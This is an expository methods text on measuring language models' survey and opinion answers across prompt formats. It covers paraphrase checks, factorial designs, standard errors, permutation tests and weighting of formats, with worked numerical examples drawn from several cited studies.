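Setting a test before running new prompts stops researchers from picking whichever format gives the most striking result. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* set such a test for two new wordings of its formal prompt. Their effects had to point the same way as the original's in at least four of the six combinations of model and question, and both wordings passed. But the researchers defined the main comparisons only after a first look at the results, which makes those comparisons less convincing.

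The same study shows why the formats should be tested at around the same time. When the researchers repeated two prompts one to two months later, the formal prompt's benefit for GPT-5.4-mini had grown from 0.057 to 0.125 on an agreement scale where 1 is perfect. Someone who tested lists one month and tables the next could mistake such a change for an effect of layout.

### Checking that the formats ask the same question

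Researchers often have a model write the alternative wordings. *State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024), an early argument for testing models with many prompts, used GPT-3.5 Turbo to write about 5,000 versions of the instructions for 25 tasks. People checked the versions and found 90 percent correct for one set of tasks and 84 percent for the other. Removing the incorrect ones barely changed the models' rankings, so Mizrahi and colleagues concluded that researchers don't need to check paraphrases by hand.

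That is reasonable with about 200 paraphrases per task, but an opinion survey might have only five. If a model supports a statement 80 percent of the time and one of the five paraphrases accidentally reverses the statement's meaning, measured support falls to (4 × 80 + 20) / 5 = 68 percent.

Paraphrases can go wrong when the instructions leave out the answer options. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (October 2026), including the options prevented a misreading by GPT-5.6 Sol. The paper gives only this one example, so it doesn't show how common the problem is, but including the options takes almost no effort.

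The researchers also used a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, to check that each paraphrase was similar to the original and that the options still made sense as answers. A later step, which replaced words with synonyms, checked only similarity. It accepted "Please elect the statement that more nearly reflects your personal views", which is odd but harmless. People still need to read the final versions, because a paraphrase that reverses the meaning could pass both checks. For example, replacing "favour" with "oppose" leaves a sentence very similar to the original, and "agree" and "disagree" still make sense as answers.

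The survey software by Kreutner and colleagues can reverse the options, swap in synonyms or delete "don't know". Reversing the options leaves the same answers available, but deleting "don't know" changes the task, even though the remaining words keep their meaning, because the model must then choose one of the other answers. Researchers can test this too, but should report it separately from changes in layout.

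### A two-by-two design

The plain, described and tabular prompts leave out one combination, a table without descriptions:

```
What should decide who gets a scarce treatment?

| Option |
|---|
| A. Need |
| B. Expected benefit |
| C. Lottery |

Answer with one letter: A, B or C.
Answer:
```

Adding it completes a two-by-two factorial design, in which descriptions are either absent or present and the layout is either a list or a table. Within each of the four formats, the researcher still has to vary the order of the options and average over it. Suppose a model then endorses expected benefit at these rates:

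| | List | Table | Effect of the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| No descriptions | 60% | 57% | −3 points |
| Descriptions | 48% | 40% | −8 points |
| Effect of descriptions | −12 points | −17 points | |

The average effect of each feature is

descriptions: (−12 − 17) / 2 = −14.5 points

table: (−3 − 8) / 2 = −5.5 points.

Descriptions therefore account for most of the 20-point drop between the plain list and the described table. They also interact with the table format, lowering support by five points more in a table than in a list. If the two effects added up, support in the described table would be 45 percent instead of 40.

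Interactions like this are harder to detect than average effects. With 400 runs per format, each average effect has a standard error (the typical distance between an estimate and the true value) of about 2.5 points. The interaction has a standard error of about 4.9 points, so an estimate of five points could easily be sampling noise. Halving the standard error would take 1,600 runs per format.

Interactions between layout and wording can be large. The vaccine study tested a list layout and formal wording, separately and together. On a question about vaccine safety, the list alone moved Claude Sonnet 4.6's distribution of answers 0.194 closer to the public's, and formal wording alone moved it 0.250 closer. Together they moved it only 0.253 closer, although their separate effects add up to 0.444.

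The claim that descriptions lower support holds in both layouts, so it is safer, at least for this model, than the claim that most answers favour expected benefit, which holds in two of the four formats. Comparing models requires running all four formats on each one.

### Crossing more than two features

In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) had 13 small models answer personality questionnaires while playing five invented people. For each person and questionnaire item, they wrote five versions each of the person's description, the instruction, the item and the option labels, which combine into 625 prompts. On one of the questionnaires, the answers to two prompts for the same person and item typically differed by half a step to one step on a five-point scale.

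They then compared the variation due to the prompt with the variation due to the person the model was playing. For example, if the four prompt features explain 5, 15, 2 and 18 percent of the variation and the person explains 20 percent, the prompt's share is 40 / (40 + 20), or 67 percent. The prompt's share was above half for many items, including some in the largest models tested (14 billion parameters).

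This share depends on how different the five people are. If all five were equally talkative, the prompt would account for nearly all the explained variation in answers about talkativeness, even if its effect was tiny. The prompts also weren't perfectly equivalent. One invented person "sometimes procrastinate[s] on financial reviews" in the original description but faces "the heavy weight of economic pressure" in a reworded one. One of the five instructions includes an example about liking to spend time with others, which could influence an answer about being talkative. Changes in the descriptions' meaning probably aren't the main cause of the results, though, because in most models the instructions and option labels moved answers further than rewording the item or the description of the person did.

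### More formats or more runs

Repeating a prompt reduces only sampling noise. Suppose a model's support for expected benefit varies between formats with a standard deviation of 12 points. Even with unlimited runs, the result from a single format will typically differ from the average across all formats by about 12 points. Averaging over k formats drawn independently at random gives a standard error of 12 / √k, which is 6 points for four formats and 3 points for 16.

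Sampling noise adds to this. When support is near 50 percent, the result of a single run has a standard deviation of about 50 points, so with n runs per format,

standard error = √(12² / k + 50² / (k × n)).

Here are three ways to spend 1,600 runs:

| Formats | Runs per format | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,600 | 12.1 points |
| 4 | 400 | 6.1 points |
| 16 | 100 | 3.3 points |

These figures don't apply to the two-by-two design, because the researcher chose its four formats deliberately rather than at random, and each shares a feature with two of the others. That design shows which feature changed the answers, while a random sample of formats estimates the average across many formats.

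### Testing whether a difference is real

When several respondents answer the same few prompts, common statistical tests can find differences that don't exist. Helm and Priebe demonstrated this in *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test* (May 2026) with models playing shoppers. Each shopper read a customer's request for a product and said whether they would also be interested in buying it. Helm and Priebe divided 50 paraphrases of a request for sneakers into two groups and tested whether the shoppers preferred one group. Both groups described the same product, so they counted any significant preference as a false alarm.

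With the usual 5 percent threshold, a valid test should give a false positive about 5 percent of the time. The sign test, which counts how many shoppers lean each way, gave false positives in 31 to 72 percent of samples with 50 shoppers across nine models. This range excludes a tenth model that always answered "yes". The sign test treats each shopper as independent evidence, but a paraphrase can push many shoppers in the same direction.

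Helm and Priebe propose a permutation test that treats each paraphrase as one piece of evidence. Its false alarm rate was between 2 and 8 percent in the same samples. The method can also compare two models that answer the same formats. Suppose model A's lead over model B, averaged over many items, is 4, 6, 3, 8, 5 and −1 points in six formats, for an average of 4.2. If the models didn't really differ, each lead would have been equally likely to favor either model. The researcher therefore recalculates the average for all 2⁶ = 64 combinations of plus and minus signs. Four of them give an average at least as far from zero as 4.2, so the p-value is 4/64, or 6.25 percent, just above the threshold.

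To reach significance with six formats, A would have to lead in all of them, which gives a p-value of 2/64, or about 3 percent. With five formats, leading in all of them isn't enough, because the p-value is still 2/32, or 6.25 percent. Helm and Priebe estimate the p-value from randomly chosen sign combinations, which is presumably how some of their tests with five paraphrases passed the threshold. With one paraphrase, the p-value would always be 100 percent, because changing the sign of a single number doesn't change its size. So they can't be right that, with enough shoppers, the test will detect any real difference even with one paraphrase.

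Their results support using more paraphrases with fewer repeats of each. They tested whether shoppers preferred sneakers or boots, with 50 shoppers and 100 runs per shopper for each product. With five paraphrases repeated 20 times, the test detected a difference in 49 percent of samples for a 14-billion-parameter Mistral model. With 20 paraphrases repeated five times, it detected one in every sample. Part of that gain must come from having more than the 32 sign combinations that five paraphrases allow, which is itself a good reason to use more paraphrases.

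The result still applied only to the model tested. An 8-billion-parameter Mistral model favoured sneakers, while a Qwen model of the same size favoured boots.

### Averaging over formats

In *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) were among the first to average a model's moral choices over several ways of asking. They gave 28 models 1,367 scenarios with two possible actions. In about half of the scenarios, one action was clearly preferable. One template asked the model to answer A or B, another asked it to repeat its chosen action, and a third asked it to say yes or no to whether it preferred one action to the other. They used each template with the actions in both orders, which made six question forms. They sampled each form five or ten times and gave all six equal weight.

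As with option order, an average near 50 percent can hide a model whose answer depends on the form. Scherrer and colleagues separate this from real indecision using entropy, which has a maximum of 1 when there are two options:

entropy of the average = average entropy within forms + inconsistency between forms.

Suppose a model always picks "need" in half the forms and picks it half the time in the others. It picks "need" 75 percent of the time on average, which gives an entropy of 0.81 bits. The entropy within each form is 0 for the first half and 1 for the second, averaging 0.50. The remaining 0.31 comes from inconsistency between forms.

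On the clear-cut scenarios, several small models had surprisingly mixed averages. Those from OpenAI were confident in each form but gave different answers in different forms, while those from Google and BigScience were consistently unsure across forms. The averages alone would not have distinguished the two groups. One weakness of the method is that the researchers recorded 50 percent when a model gave no valid answer to a scenario in some form, which makes a refusal look like indecision.

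*Measuring the Machine* (2026) averages models' answers over 6 to 20 paraphrases of each World Values Survey question. Models sometimes answered differently depending on whether "God" had a capital letter or "organisation" was spelled with a z, and averaging evens out these differences. Models also preferred "somewhat important" to "moderately important", and paraphrasing only the question can't remove that preference.

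How to summarise the results depends on their use. Mizrahi and colleagues suggest the average across prompts for developers who want to know how robust a model is, and the maximum for someone who can choose the best prompt for one application. On a rhyming task, Falcon 7B scored 0.74 with its best prompt but only 0.17 on average. The maximum has no counterpart for opinions, because choosing the prompt that produces the most support for need would mean choosing the answer. But a hospital that will always use the same prompt should care more about the result for that prompt than about an average.

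### Deciding which formats count

Scherrer and colleagues acknowledge that the researcher has to decide how much weight each form gets, and that this choice can change the conclusion. In the two-by-two example, equal weights put average support for expected benefit at 51.25 percent, a narrow majority. If 70 percent of real prompts were tables with descriptions and the other three formats had 10 percent each, the average would be

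0.7 × 40 + 0.1 × (60 + 48 + 57) = 44.5 percent.

Neither average matches the model's behavior in any one format. A system that always uses the described table would endorse expected benefit 40 percent of the time.

If the descriptions change what "expected benefit" means, the equal-weight average mixes answers to two different questions. The researcher can still average over layout and report separate figures for the bare label (58.5 percent) and the described rule (44 percent).

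The share of formats in which a claim holds also depends on which formats researchers choose to include. Adding ten lists that differ only in spacing would probably raise the share of formats in which most answers favour expected benefit, without adding much evidence. Researchers can make their choice visible by writing the formats down in advance, but it could still be a poor choice.

One design takes its formats from real use. For *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) started with 1.77 million opening messages that people had sent to chatbots. They made 3,916 templates from the requests for help with writing about political issues, keeping the users' spelling mistakes. They combined these with 212 issues, each in neutral, positive and negative versions, to make about 2.49 million prompts. A model might have to write a blog post, a speech or a rap about AI regulation.

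The researchers tested eight models from late 2024 on 1,000 of the templates, with five replies to each prompt. Llama 3.1 70B classified each reply on a five-step scale from entirely positive to entirely negative, with a separate category for refusals. It rarely confused positive with negative, but was less reliable at telling whether a reply was mostly or entirely one or the other. On the neutral versions, each model took one stance in at least half its replies on more than 70 percent of the issues, counting neutrality as a stance. This is a fairly weak test of consistency, since a model could pass it while taking other stances in nearly half its replies.

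The models' patterns of answers were also very similar. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different), the two least similar models differed by 0.02 on average. The clearest exceptions were China's political system and its internet restrictions, on which Qwen 2.5 72B was less negative than the others.

IssueBench is a better basis for choosing which formats to test than a list of prompts invented by researchers, but only for writing requests in English. It also counts each distinct template once, so an unusual request for a spy film has as much weight as a common request for an essay. And a text's stance may reflect its genre, since almost anyone asked for a song about helping the homeless would write something favourable.

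Writing requests also can't replace every survey question. If a researcher asked for essays about treating the sickest first, maximising benefit and holding a lottery, a model might write favourably about all three. The researcher would still have to ask it to choose between them to find out which rule it would rank first.
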